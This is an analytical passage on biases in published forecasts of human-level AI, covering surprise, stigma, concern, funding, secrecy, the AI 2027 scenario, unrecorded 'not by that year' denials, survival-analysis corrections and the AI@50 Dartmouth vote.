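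Growth forecasters and AI forecasters also face different rewards. A growth forecast can prove right within about a year, but nobody who predicts AI in 2080 can expect to enjoy being right. AI forecasters who want to be known for having been right therefore have a reason to prefer early dates, within their own careers, that growth forecasters lack. AI forecasters who want attention when they publish could get as much from a startlingly late date as from an early one.

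### The predictions people remember

Striking predictions also have an advantage after publication, because later writers choose which old ones to repeat. Two of the best known were made by AI pioneers. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

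Muehlhauser checked the sources and found both predictions less clear than their fame suggests. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in flexible physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so it isn't clear that he meant human-level AI. Minsky denied the *Life* quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. The article was unreliable in other ways. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and included a scenario of a robot exploring the moon for months when, according to one historian, the real machine could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that AI might take from four to 400 years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981, so what Minsky thought in 1970 remains uncertain.

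Some famous early predictions about AI were optimistic, but the people who made them were not typical. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to design ever better machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1967 Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation. In a 1972 survey of British and American computer scientists, however, 42% expected human-level systems to take more than 50 years, and 27% expected them within 20. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes the respondents as apparently more pessimistic than the six people whose early statements are in the MIRI dataset.

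People who doubted that human-level AI would come soon left few quotable statements. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about when it would come, and thought it possible that sceptics were less motivated to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that tasks such as pattern recognition might require a new type of computer. He gave no date for human-level AI, so he would not appear in a list of failed forecasts.

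A collection of famous failed forecasts can include only dates that have already passed, so its dates will be early whatever the field believed. A forecast made in 1960 for 2060, for example, cannot have failed yet. This bias would exist even if everyone had written down a date and later writers had repeated every date equally often. Such a collection can show that some prominent people were badly wrong, but not that their colleagues agreed with them. Muehlhauser nevertheless concluded that there was considerable hype between 1956 and 1973, though it was less extreme than the best-known quotations imply.

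### The cost of an odd opinion

The main objection to the surprise mechanism is that unusual opinions attract disapproval as well as interest. A researcher who predicts AI within five years may get an article out of it but lose the respect of colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, argued that people with early dates face most of this disapproval. In his account, people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet in public or were vague about their reasons. He thought they did this partly for secrecy and partly because the wider public regarded early dates as crazier than late ones.

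Kokotajlo supported this with an informal poll in which people's own reasoning gave earlier dates than their final views, which also accounted for other people's opinions. This is weak evidence, as he said. People often have good reasons to defer to others, even without stigma. But if people with early dates stay silent, others will defer to a consensus that looks later than it is, and stigma will affect what people believe as well as what they say.

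Stigma can outweigh the effects described so far. If the fifth of the lognormal field with the earliest predictions stays silent, the published median is the whole field's 60th percentile, or 36.7 years instead of 30. If the fifth with the latest predictions also stays silent, the median returns to 30 years.

The history of AI suggests that surprising predictions are not always easier to publish. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned from the failure of their earlier hopes, so an early date would have been more surprising than in 1960. If surprise were what mattered most, such dates should have been easy to publish. Yet the search behind the MIRI dataset found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been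 on the border of "crackpottery", and that many critics thought it had crossed over. Researchers in a field with that reputation had good reason to avoid bold predictions.

The gap has other possible explanations besides stigma. Perhaps few researchers held early views by then, and Muehlhauser warned that the collection mostly contained forecasts its compilers could easily find. But any reward for being surprising was evidently too weak to produce many predictions in those two decades.

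Stating an unusual view may also help some people and harm others. The economists who strayed furthest from the consensus were the independent and the well established, who could profit from attention or withstand being wrong. A famous professor or an author with a book to sell might gain from predicting an unusual date that would harm a doctoral student. How unusual the date is probably matters too. A date somewhat earlier than the audience expects can be interesting, while a much earlier one makes the speaker look like a crank. If so, people would be more likely to speak as their views moved away from the perceived consensus, up to a point, and less likely beyond that point.

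The previous section suggested a survey asking researchers for their dates and whether they had ever given them in public. If it also asked what dates they think their colleagues and the public expect, it could show whether surprise or stigma has the stronger effect. The analysis would compare people who hold the same date but disagree about how unusual it is. Surprise has the stronger effect if those who think their date is more unusual give it in public more often, and stigma does if they give it less often. Because the people compared hold the same date, the result could not be due to greater worry among those who expect AI soon. The survey would have to be anonymous, since a stigma strong enough to keep people from publishing a date might also stop them from admitting to it under their own names.

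## Concern about near events and the rewards for publishing early dates

As a second mechanism, AI Impacts argued that concern about an event rises sharply as the event approaches, so people who expect human-level AI in a decade will worry and talk about it more than people who expect it in a century. This mechanism does not depend on what the audience expects, whereas a reward for surprise favours early dates only if the audience expects late ones. AI Impacts cited no data for this mechanism or for its suggestion that publishers prefer worrying claims.

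Concern and rewards can shift public predictions toward early dates only if expecting AI soon makes people more concerned, that concern leads them to speak publicly, and publishers, readers or funders favour what they say. The concern doesn't have to be fear, because someone who expects AI to cure their illness in ten years has as much reason to talk about it as someone who expects it to kill them.

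Rewards for early dates can cause exaggeration like Ben's as well as publication bias. If a magazine turns down an article predicting AI in 2060, its author may stay silent or may change the date to 2040. Readers cannot tell whether the magazine's predictions are early because some authors stayed silent or because some changed their dates.

### From an early date to concern, and from concern to speech

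To illustrate how much bias concern could produce, suppose people's concern is about 3% lower for each extra year they expect AI to take. Someone who expects it in a century would then be about a fifteenth as concerned as someone who expects it in a decade. In the field described earlier, timelines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. If people's chance of speaking publicly were proportional to their concern, the median public prediction would be almost seven years earlier than the median for the whole field. If that chance depended on concern more weakly, so that someone half as concerned was still 71% as likely to speak, the gap would be about three and a half years.

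Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes past debates in a way that fits the first step. People who expected advanced AI early argued that preparing for it could take years or decades, so the work should start at once. Opponents who expected it later replied that nothing suggested AI would become very advanced within, say, 30 years, so everyone should ignore such concerns and deal with bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. These opponents still talked about AI, but discussing those problems gave them little reason to mention a date for human-level AI.

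Expecting AI soon also affects people's private decisions. The 2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. It describes people there asking whether it was ethical to have children who might not grow up, and saying there was no point in saving for retirement. Someone who expects AI in 2090 doesn't face these concerns, so they have fewer occasions to bring up AI timelines.

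Concern doesn't always fall quickly as the predicted date gets further away, though. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, dismisses timelines of two to three years but wants society to work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". He has also published a great deal on the subject. If many people react to 20 years as he does, concern will fall little until the predicted dates are very late.

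The causation could also run from concern to early dates. *Consider chilling out in 2028* speculates that some people carry an old distress unrelated to AI, attach it to a plausible danger, and then describe that danger for effect rather than accuracy. The post offers no evidence for this and admits that it would be hard to disprove. Because of this possibility, a survey that found more concern among people with early dates would not show which came first. To find out, researchers could randomly assign participants to see a good argument for either an early date or a late one, then measure how worried each group was and how willing to write about it.

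Whether the worry or the early date came first matters more for accuracy than for publication bias. Dates that people adopted out of worry are poor evidence about AI. But even when the worry came first, published dates will be earlier than those of the field as a whole if worried people also talk more.

The post also suggests why campaigners might favour near dates. It says that alarm gets people moving in a burning house, but leaves everyone exhausted and no safer in a house that is sinking into quicksand over decades. A campaign that relies on alarm works better if the danger is near. The author thought that people worried about AI had relied on alarm for about two decades, and expected them to respond to a quiet 2028 by moving the date back slightly and saying that AI was still imminent.

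### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027, is the clearest recent case of an early date attracting attention. The AI Futures Project finished a draft in December 2024 and published it in April 2025 after months of editing. The writers noted in a front-page footnote that their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were somewhat later than 2027. Kokotajlo also gave slightly later dates in interviews, including the first one about the scenario.

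In the summer of 2025, a LessWrong reader asked whether the AI 2027 team had really thought AI was that close or had chosen a date near enough to scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had really thought so. He now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and said his timeline had lengthened by about a year over the previous year. That puts his median around the end of 2027 in mid-2024, before the team had finished its draft. The date in the title therefore seems to have been close to his median when the project began, and about a year earlier than his median by the summer of 2025.

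The choice of title involved more than the forecast. Kokotajlo saw the scenario as a sequel to his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which he thought had held up well. When the team polled its members, he ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third, though even the third had a proposed web address that included the year. In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than the title they used. One objection to that title was that the scenario says little about superintelligence and is mostly about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

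*AI 2027* reached far more people than most forecasts do. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched the team's interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Someone else's video about it later drew millions of views. This is some evidence that the public rewards early dates, but the scenario also had an animated website, a detailed story, a set of technical forecasts and help from the well-known blogger Scott Alexander. One critic of its forecasting model thought it might have succeeded because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research. A fair test of the date's effect would compare it with an equally polished scenario set in 2040.

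Many readers remembered the year but not the footnote. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed judging in January 2028 how much the *AI 2027* scenario had got right. It said people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if life then felt much as it had in 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment that this test would come too early. He said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that *AI 2027* was "particularly aggressive" compared with the median. He estimated that the test made no sense under about 80% of recorded predictions.

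Another participant guessed that the writers gave AI by 2027 only a 10% chance, but thought that most people gave it 0.1% and needed to take it seriously. The guess was wrong about Kokotajlo, but someone replied that most people don't know what to do with a 10% chance of disaster and treat it either as something that won't happen or as something that will. Publicising such a scenario would therefore move them from expecting nothing to expecting this particular story, rather than raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%.

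In this case, an early date can enter the record without anyone misreporting a belief. The writers gave their medians, but someone compiling predictions from the title would record 2027. Readers who took the title as a median would also think the field expected AI sooner than it did.

The same misunderstanding may later damage the credibility of people with other forecasts. A critic the team interviewed early in the project complained that the title gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain "at the expense of more cooperative actors". Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected in time. Another commenter thought the title made little difference, because nobody would hold it against the writers if AI was transforming the world by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have protected them from criticism if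 it wasn't.

### Planning for early dates

In the same 2025 discussion, Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines but thought there was a good reason for it. A sensible society has to act now if AI will arrive very soon, but can decide later if it will arrive late. On this view, early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had earlier set out a more careful version of this argument, in work on how to allocate effort against a risk across time. If a problem needs solving soon, fewer people will have worked on it by the deadline. The first efforts on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, so an extra year of work is worth more when the deadline is near. People also have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future than in the distant future.

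Suppose someone thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 10 years and a 70% chance of arriving in 40. Suppose also that researchers do one unit of work a year, and that the benefit from a total of W units is proportional to the logarithm of W, so the benefit of one extra unit is roughly proportional to 1/W.

| | AI in 10 years | AI in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Work done by then | 10 units | 40 units |
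| Benefit of one extra unit | 1/10 | 1/40 |
| Probability × benefit | 0.030 | 0.0175 |

If the extra unit can help in only one of the two cases, it should go to the early one, where its expected benefit is 1.7 times as great, even though the person's median date is 40 years away. The early case remains the better choice as long as its probability is above 20%.

If everyone in a field had these odds and wrote about the scenario most worth working on, every article would describe AI in 10 years, while every survey respondent would give a median of 40. The earlier formulas cannot produce this gap, because they assign each person one date and require people to disagree. Here everyone agrees, and nobody is silent or dishonest. The gap arises because each person chooses to publicise one part of their forecast, and someone compiling the articles mistakes that part for the median.

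The argument for giving early scenarios priority also has limits. A commenter in an older LessWrong discussion used a kitchen example to explain that urgency depends on how long a job takes as well as on its deadline. If bread is due in an hour and coffee in 15 minutes, the oven may need preheating now, but the coffee takes ten minutes and can wait for five. Some preparations for AI in 40 years might similarly have to start today. Early scenarios may also be too early for extra work to help. Habryka himself said that timelines of less than five years looked very hard and that he saw a lot of hope in those of 5 to 15 years. If he is right, extra effort may help most if it goes toward later dates than the ones that attract the most publicity.

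Another participant in the 2025 discussion accepted that early scenarios might deserve extra attention but argued that they get it because they are exciting and easy to pass on. On this view, there is no reason to expect the attention they get to match the attention they deserve, and the two might differ by more than a factor of ten. The participant advised removing the effect of publicity first and then deciding how much extra weight the early scenarios should have. Habryka largely agreed. He wanted more coverage of later dates and said he would be excited to work with people on scenarios like *AI 2027* with longer timelines.

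Governments can prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI before agreeing on how likely it is, and without claiming that it is the most likely future. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts about AI to construct scenarios rather than treating them as point estimates. They compare early arrival to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which requires comprehensive plans even if officials think it unlikely.

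Sarma and colleagues also expect that planning for difficult scenarios will often produce tools that help in easier ones. To the extent that they are right, the model above overstates the conflict between the two cases, because the same work counts in both. Some policies hardly depend on the date. Sarma and colleagues think investment in innovation should continue whatever officials believe about timelines, and changes to workforce policy can wait for measurable effects on jobs. The date matters most for measures that take a long time to prepare and would be useless after AI arrives.

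### Money and standing

An early date can attract money as well as attention. In 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that people who claim AGI is near get funding more easily, and that this pushes public discussion towards short timelines. She called the result a scam. To show how far this had gone, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AI to bring about a "singularity" within ten years. She also took researchers' hostile replies to Marcus, a longtime critic of the dominant approach to AI, as evidence that the field discouraged doubts.

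Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. One researcher whose reply Taylor had quoted wrote that she had taken it slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus. Taylor apologised and added a note. Another participant thought the researcher had been objecting to Marcus claiming credit for ideas, not defending short timelines.

Scott Alexander replied that businesses probably were too optimistic, for about the reasons Taylor gave, but that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits. He also thought that someone could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards *late* dates. Evidence that would turn up whether or not a claim is true does not support the claim, and someone profits from almost any opinion. As a better method, Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable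 saying and seeing whether early or late dates came up more often. He also objected to calling people liars for honestly reporting conclusions affected by unconscious bias.

Taylor answered that she could not have made an equally strong case for the opposite bias without lying. She pointed out that courts hear arguments for both sides and still find one stronger. She accepted that some pressure existed towards mainstream views, including fairly long timelines, but said it did not cancel the pressures she had described. She was right that two sides can both have arguments without being equally strong. But in her essay she claimed an overall bias towards early dates, and listing pressures in one direction cannot establish the net effect.

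Nonprofits have these incentives too. A participant in the discussion noted that universities and think tanks sell advice, and that nothing advertises it better than a new technology with great opportunities and risks that only experts can help manage. An organisation that studies the dangers of AI has more to offer a donor if AI is coming in 10 years than in 80.

However, the reward may not keep growing as the predicted date gets earlier. A donor who believes that AI will arrive next year may conclude that a new research institute cannot help, and an investor may conclude that it is too late to back a new company. Both would probably prefer a date soon enough to matter and late enough for their money to have an effect. If so, forecasts of perhaps 5 to 15 years would attract more funding than forecasts of one year or 50. That would still make published forecasts earlier than the field's views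 if its median forecast were 30 years.

The strongest argument against Taylor came from another participant, who wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019 and that the field associated short ones with hype. Many researchers feared losing credibility and funding if the excitement collapsed, especially those who had lived through earlier "AI winters", when failed hopes led to funding cuts. They regarded late dates as properly sceptical and scientifically respectable. As evidence, the participant linked to public statements by leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away.

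These public statements are also counterexamples to the idea that people who predict late dates have no reason to speak up. Well-known researchers made them to correct what they saw as hype.

Both sides may have described real incentives that affect different people. A founder who needs money this year benefits immediately from predicting an early date. If the prediction fails, the founder may by then have a successful company or have left the field. A professor who will need grants for another 30 years has more to lose from a failed prediction. If these incentives affect what people publish, people raising money for a single venture should give earlier public dates than people with long careers in the field, even if their private beliefs are the same. Failed predictions can also harm others. If one company's broken promise makes funders distrust AI in general, every research group loses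 money, including those that made no promise. The critic of *AI 2027*'s title made the same complaint about credibility.

Incentives can also affect what people believe. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's influential model put the median around 2050 but misjudged the rate of progress in algorithms. After the error came to light, one commentator said that it might have changed the result, or that social pressure might have more or less fixed the answer in advance. In the second case, if Cotra had used the correct figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted other parts of the model until the date looked reasonable again. The commentator did not accuse Cotra of deceiving anyone and described this as the kind of motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time.

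The pressure in that example would have favoured a late date, but a company's staff could reason their way to an early one in the same way. An anonymous survey would not reveal this, because people who have come to believe what suits them will give the same date in private as in public. Comparing surveys with public statements can therefore measure how incentives affect what people say and who says it, but not how they affect what people believe.

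Marcus argues that alarm and commercial promotion have helped each other. In his view, people who warned that AGI was near made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved to be, and their warnings drowned out many calmer predictions. Investors could plausibly take a warning that a company is about to build something dangerous as a sign that the product will be powerful. But Marcus does not say how many calmer predictions there were, and he has a stake in the dispute because he made some of them.

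About six years after Taylor's essay, a participant in the discussion conceded that they had been much too pessimistic about AI's ordinary economic and practical effects. They said the "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been "directionally correct" in 2019 that people underrated AI, although AGI might have been the wrong name for what was coming and some of the boosters' arguments were bad. This doesn't refute Taylor's claim about funding, since people can have a financial reason to make a claim that turns out to be right. But it does show the danger of treating an incentive to give early dates as evidence that the dates are wrong.

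### Leaders who ask for a slowdown

In 2026, some leaders of AI companies forecast rapid progress and also asked for the industry to slow down. A desire to attract investment would explain the forecasts, since early dates help to raise money, but not the requests, since a slowdown would delay the products that the money is meant to pay for. A sincere belief that powerful and dangerous AI is close would explain both.

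Self-interest could still explain both in other ways. A company ahead of its rivals may benefit from rules that keep every company where it is. A leader who offers to slow down only if every competitor does the same gives up nothing until they agree, which may never happen. Asking for restraint may also reassure regulators and customers, and it implies that the company's technology is powerful enough to need restraining. A request for a slowdown is therefore only modest evidence of sincerity.

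A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches are. If it delays a profitable product while its competitors carry on, it gives up income to act on what it says. Spending can also be informative. Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment as a set of informed bets by people who will lose money if they are wrong. A company that builds data centres on the assumption of rapid progress will be left with expensive, underused buildings if progress stalls. But leaders often bet other people's money, and a data centre can be profitable without human-level AI, so they are betting on growing demand for AI more than on any date.

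### Silence for fear of hastening AI

Concern can also keep people quiet. Someone who expects AI soon because two known techniques would work well together might not want to say so, in case another researcher reads it and combines them. A participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay compared this to scientists who suspected that nuclear weapons were possible, when open discussion would have had drawbacks and secrecy was sensible. This pressure keeps early dates out of the record, and it most affects people who both expect AI soon and fear it, the same people AI Impacts expected to speak most.

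Another participant replied that people could publish their dates without their reasons. They could give a full set of probabilities by year and add, for example, that 60% of their reasoning rested on technical ideas they would not share and 40% on general trends. This would make the early date public without telling anyone how to build the AI.

Others can still learn something from a published date, however. The participant who had defended secrecy gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States had justified with implausible savings. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy. No such use existed, but the participant thought that if one had, the Soviets could probably have worked it out because the Americans seemed to know something. Similarly, a respected researcher who suddenly announced a very early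 date might prompt others to look for the reason. The effect is probably smaller when many people already give early dates in public, since others can infer little about any particular technique from one more.

Secrecy also makes the public argument look one-sided. If someone writes that biological weapons are too hard to make to be worth worrying about, an expert who knows otherwise can't safely rebut the claim by publishing instructions. Taylor said she would have written a substantially different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments that AGI is near convincing. A critic took this as a sign that people who reject those arguments feel free to say so, while people who accept them may feel they should keep quiet. If that is common, technical criticism of early dates will appear in public more often than the technical case for them.

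It is hard to know how common this secrecy is. People who claim to have secret reasons cannot prove it without revealing them, so outsiders must either trust them or find someone both sides trust. Some participants also noted that sharing an idea does less harm if the idea is likely to be wrong. People who are confident of a specific route to AI should therefore be more likely to stay silent for the sake of secrecy than people who extrapolate from general trends.

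People who refuse to give a date may convey one anyway. In a later LessWrong discussion, a writer who had attacked forecasts around 2050 insisted he had been saying that nobody knew. A reader replied that the writer had rarely objected to very early forecasts, and inferred from this and some of his other remarks that his real median was between 2028 and 2030. Readers may well come away with an early date in such cases, but someone compiling stated predictions would have nothing to record.

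Secrecy would have to be widespread to cancel a strong bias toward early dates. In the earlier example of 200 researchers, 20 of the 50 speakers expected AI in 10 years, and the public median was 20 years while the field's was 30. If half of those 20 kept quiet for fear of hastening AI, the public median would still be 20 years. If all of them did, it would rise to 30 and match the field's. With a continuous range of dates, the median would shift more gradually, but a few cautious people still would not move it far.

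An anonymous survey should recover many of these missing dates, because a single year among more than a thousand unnamed answers gives no hint of a technique or of who believes in it. But the people most likely to know of a promising technique may work at companies that the surveys cover poorly, and they may have promised their employers not to discuss their work.

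## Predictions of "not by that year" that go unrecorded

Secrecy keeps some early dates out of the record, but late views often go missing because people tend to express them by denying someone else's date. "Human-level AI will not be here by 2050" is a reverse prediction. It makes a definite claim about the future without saying when AI will come, so a list of predicted years would leave it out.

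AI Impacts described two ways that "not by that year" views go unrecorded. Someone compiling predictions may leave out a statement that appears in the source, a mistake that someone can later correct. Or a person who holds this view may never state it, because nothing prompted them to mention AI.

### Denials that compilers left out

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. AI Impacts found that the MIRI dataset included the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not as one by Kapor.

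If anything, Kapor had the better claim to be on the list. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) says that Kapor predicted, with $20,000 at stake, that no machine would pass the test by 2029, and that Kurzweil "countered". But Kapor gave no year of his own. In his essay about the bet, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he called it "impossible to foresee when, or even if" a machine could fool a human judge, so a compiler could have recorded only "not by 2029" for him.

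The omission has nothing to do with which of them is right. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kapor may well lose, but in 2002 his view was as much a part of the range of opinion as Kurzweil's.

Armstrong and Sotala defined their subject in a way that made this kind of omission likely. They accepted in principle that a negative claim is a valid prediction, but for their analysis they wanted timelines, meaning predictions that give a date by which to expect AI. They used Kurzweil's 2029 claim as an example of a timeline that needed no rewording. They put arguments that AI is impossible in a separate category, along with general remarks about the field.

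A second error in the dataset produced several estimates of "70 years". These came from a group that had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The compilers recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and ignored the rest.

Such entries reveal little about the group because the recorded figure is just the number in the question. Suppose ten people expect AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, which gives a median of 55. If an interviewer asks whether AI will arrive within 70 years, seven of them say yes, and the compiler records seven predictions of 70 years, which is 15 years later than the median. If the interviewer asks about 30 years instead, three people say yes, and the recorded figure is 25 years earlier than the median.

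So this error can make a record earlier or later. Leaving out the denials makes it earlier, but treating "within 70 years" as "in 70 years" makes it later. If the phrase were read as a range, Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn it into 35 years.

AI Impacts considers the problem at least partly resolved in its revised dataset. The median stayed the same, but AI Impacts made so many other changes at once that this is weak evidence of how much the missing denials had affected it.

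Compilers can also record a denial but cause confusion by filing it under the year it names. *2025 in AI predictions*, which its compiler calls a convenience sample, lists under 2026 both Musk's prediction of superintelligence by that year and a remark by the technology executive Bindu Reddy that true AGI "is at least 18 months away". Anyone who counted every entry under 2026 as a forecast of advanced AI in 2026 would wrongly include Reddy's, though sorting by year is sensible for someone who plans to check predictions as they fall due.

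### Late believers who never speak

To illustrate the other kind of loss, AI Impacts imagined ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the 21st century. Those who expect it before 2050 have to mention it, because it would be part of the world they are describing, while the others can leave it out.

If each author expects AI in the middle of their decade, the dates are 2005, 2015, 2025 and so on up to 2095. The median is 2025 for the five authors who mention AI and 2050 for all ten. The record is therefore 25 years too early, even though no author lied or worried about how an opinion would sound.

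The size of the error depends on the year the books are about:

| Subject of the books | Authors who mention AI | Their median | Gap from all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2030 | 3 | 2015 | 35 years |
| The year 2050 | 5 | 2025 | 25 years |
| The year 2070 | 7 | 2035 | 15 years |
| The year 2100 | 10 | 2050 | none |

People discuss the next decade or two far more than the end of the century, so most conversations resemble the top of this table more than the bottom. The example is extreme in assuming that every early author speaks and no late author does. A real author who expects AI in 2055 would probably say it was coming.

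People who expect AGI later do speak up when someone publicly predicts an early date. After Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet against him. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), the technology entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk did not respond. The writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. But Musk chose the year, so the offers show only that his opponents expected AGI after 2029, which could mean 2035 or 2200.

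A compiler who searches for statements about AI will miss the five authors who expect human-level AI after 2050 but don't mention it in their books. If the compiler instead lists every book about 2050 and reads them all, he or she will find five that describe the year without human-level AI. This is weak evidence that those authors expect it later, since they may not have thought about AI, but it does show that half the authors made no prediction.

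### What "not by 2050" can contribute

Statisticians call a prediction of "not by 2050" a censored observation, because the predicted date is known to be later than 2050 but not how much later. Censored observations are common in medicine. If a trial ends after five years with half the patients alive, nobody knows how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look far deadlier than it is.

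The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which takes the known dates in order and calculates what share of the people still waiting at each date remain after it. Suppose the five late authors had each written "not by 2050".

| Date | Authors still waiting | Share left after this date | Share of all ten expecting AI later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2015 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
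| 2025 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 2035 | 7 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 2045 | 6 | 5/6 | 50% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the new fraction. In symbols, the share who expect AI after time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all dates tᵢ up to t

where dᵢ is the number of people who expect AI at tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still waiting just before it. The late authors never supply a dᵢ, but they count in every nᵢ. Without them the first fraction would be 4/5 instead of 9/10, and the curve would reach zero in 2045.

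The estimate correctly shows that half the authors expect AI by 2050, but it can't show when the other five expect it. It would be the same if they expected AI in 2051, in 2500 or never. The exact median can't be calculated either. With ten people, it lies halfway between the fifth date, which is 2045, and the sixth, which is some time after 2050, so it is later than mid-2047.

When every denial is about the same year, simple counting gives the same answer, five out of ten. The method becomes useful when the denials are about different years. Suppose two of the late authors had instead said only that AI would not arrive by 2020. They would count as waiting in 2005 and 2015 and then drop out of the calculation. The later fractions would become 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, and the estimate would be that 60% of the authors expect AI by 2050.

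That is too high, because only half of them do. The method assumes that people who drop out resemble those who remain. Three of the six remaining authors expect AI between 2020 and 2050, so the method in effect counts one of the two dropouts as expecting it in that period too.

This assumption is reasonable when a publisher or survey researcher picks the year, but much less so when speakers pick it themselves. A founder who says that a product is "at least three years away" often means about three years, so treating the remark as an open-ended denial puts the date too late. Kapor denied that the test would be passed by 2029 because that was the year of the bet, and he might have denied 2060 just as readily. Treating him as a typical person who expected the test to be passed after 2029 would put his date too early.

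Kaplan–Meier also needs exact dates for everyone else, but many predictions give only a period. If the periods do not overlap, counting the people in each one is enough. If they do overlap, the standard method is Turnbull's. Suppose two people say "within 20 years", one says "between 20 and 40 years" and one says "within 40 years". The last answer could belong to either half of the 40 years. Turnbull's method starts with a guess, such as an even split between the halves, divides the last answer in that proportion, recalculates the shares and repeats until they stop changing. The result here is two thirds in the first 20 years and one third in the second.

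The revised MIRI dataset has the right form for this, with one column for "more likely than not" years and another for "less likely than not" years. But AI Impacts took the median of each column separately. Someone like Kapor, who gave only a "not by that year" prediction, has no entry in the first column, so he is left out of its median, 2037, which is the later of the two. An interval method would use both columns together and count everyone once.

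### The vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006, a conference called AI@50 marked 50 years since the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. The audience included every living participant in the original workshop, other prominent researchers, a group of graduate students and a few theoreticians. They answered multiple-choice questions on voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained some of them for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

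One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

| Answer | Votes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 6 |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 9 |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 23 |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 73 |
| Never | 50 | 123 |

Only 23 of the 123 voters chose a period with an end. A compiler who wanted dates would keep those 23, whose median answer was 26 to 50 years. The other 100 voters (81%) gave later answers, so the median of all 123 was more than 50 years.

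Two other questions from that day show the same pattern. Asked when people would understand the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, 51 of 110 voters chose a period of up to 50 years. The median of those 51 is 11 to 25 years, and the median of all 110 is more than 50. On a similar question about the brain's basic operations, 44 of 89 voters chose a period within 50 years. Their median is also 11 to 25 years, but the median of all 89 is in the category that Müller and Bostrom give as "within the next 100 years or more". If one voter had switched to a period within 50 years, the median of all 89 would have fallen there too. The overall medians for the other two questions are not as close to the 50-year cutoff.

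The 50 "never" votes on the main question deserve some suspicion. Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, noted that many voters were college students, not AI experts. He also thought that some people had taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness, and that far fewer would have answered "never" if the question had been about machines replacing people in almost all jobs. He may be right, but even without the "never" votes, the median answer of the remaining 73 voters was more than 50 years. The full group's median would have fallen within 50 years only if at least 39 of the 50 had chosen one of the three bounded periods instead.

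The wording could also have made answers earlier, because the question was about the *earliest* date. A voter who thought AI was possible in 40 years and likely in 80 might have pressed the button for 26 to 50 years.

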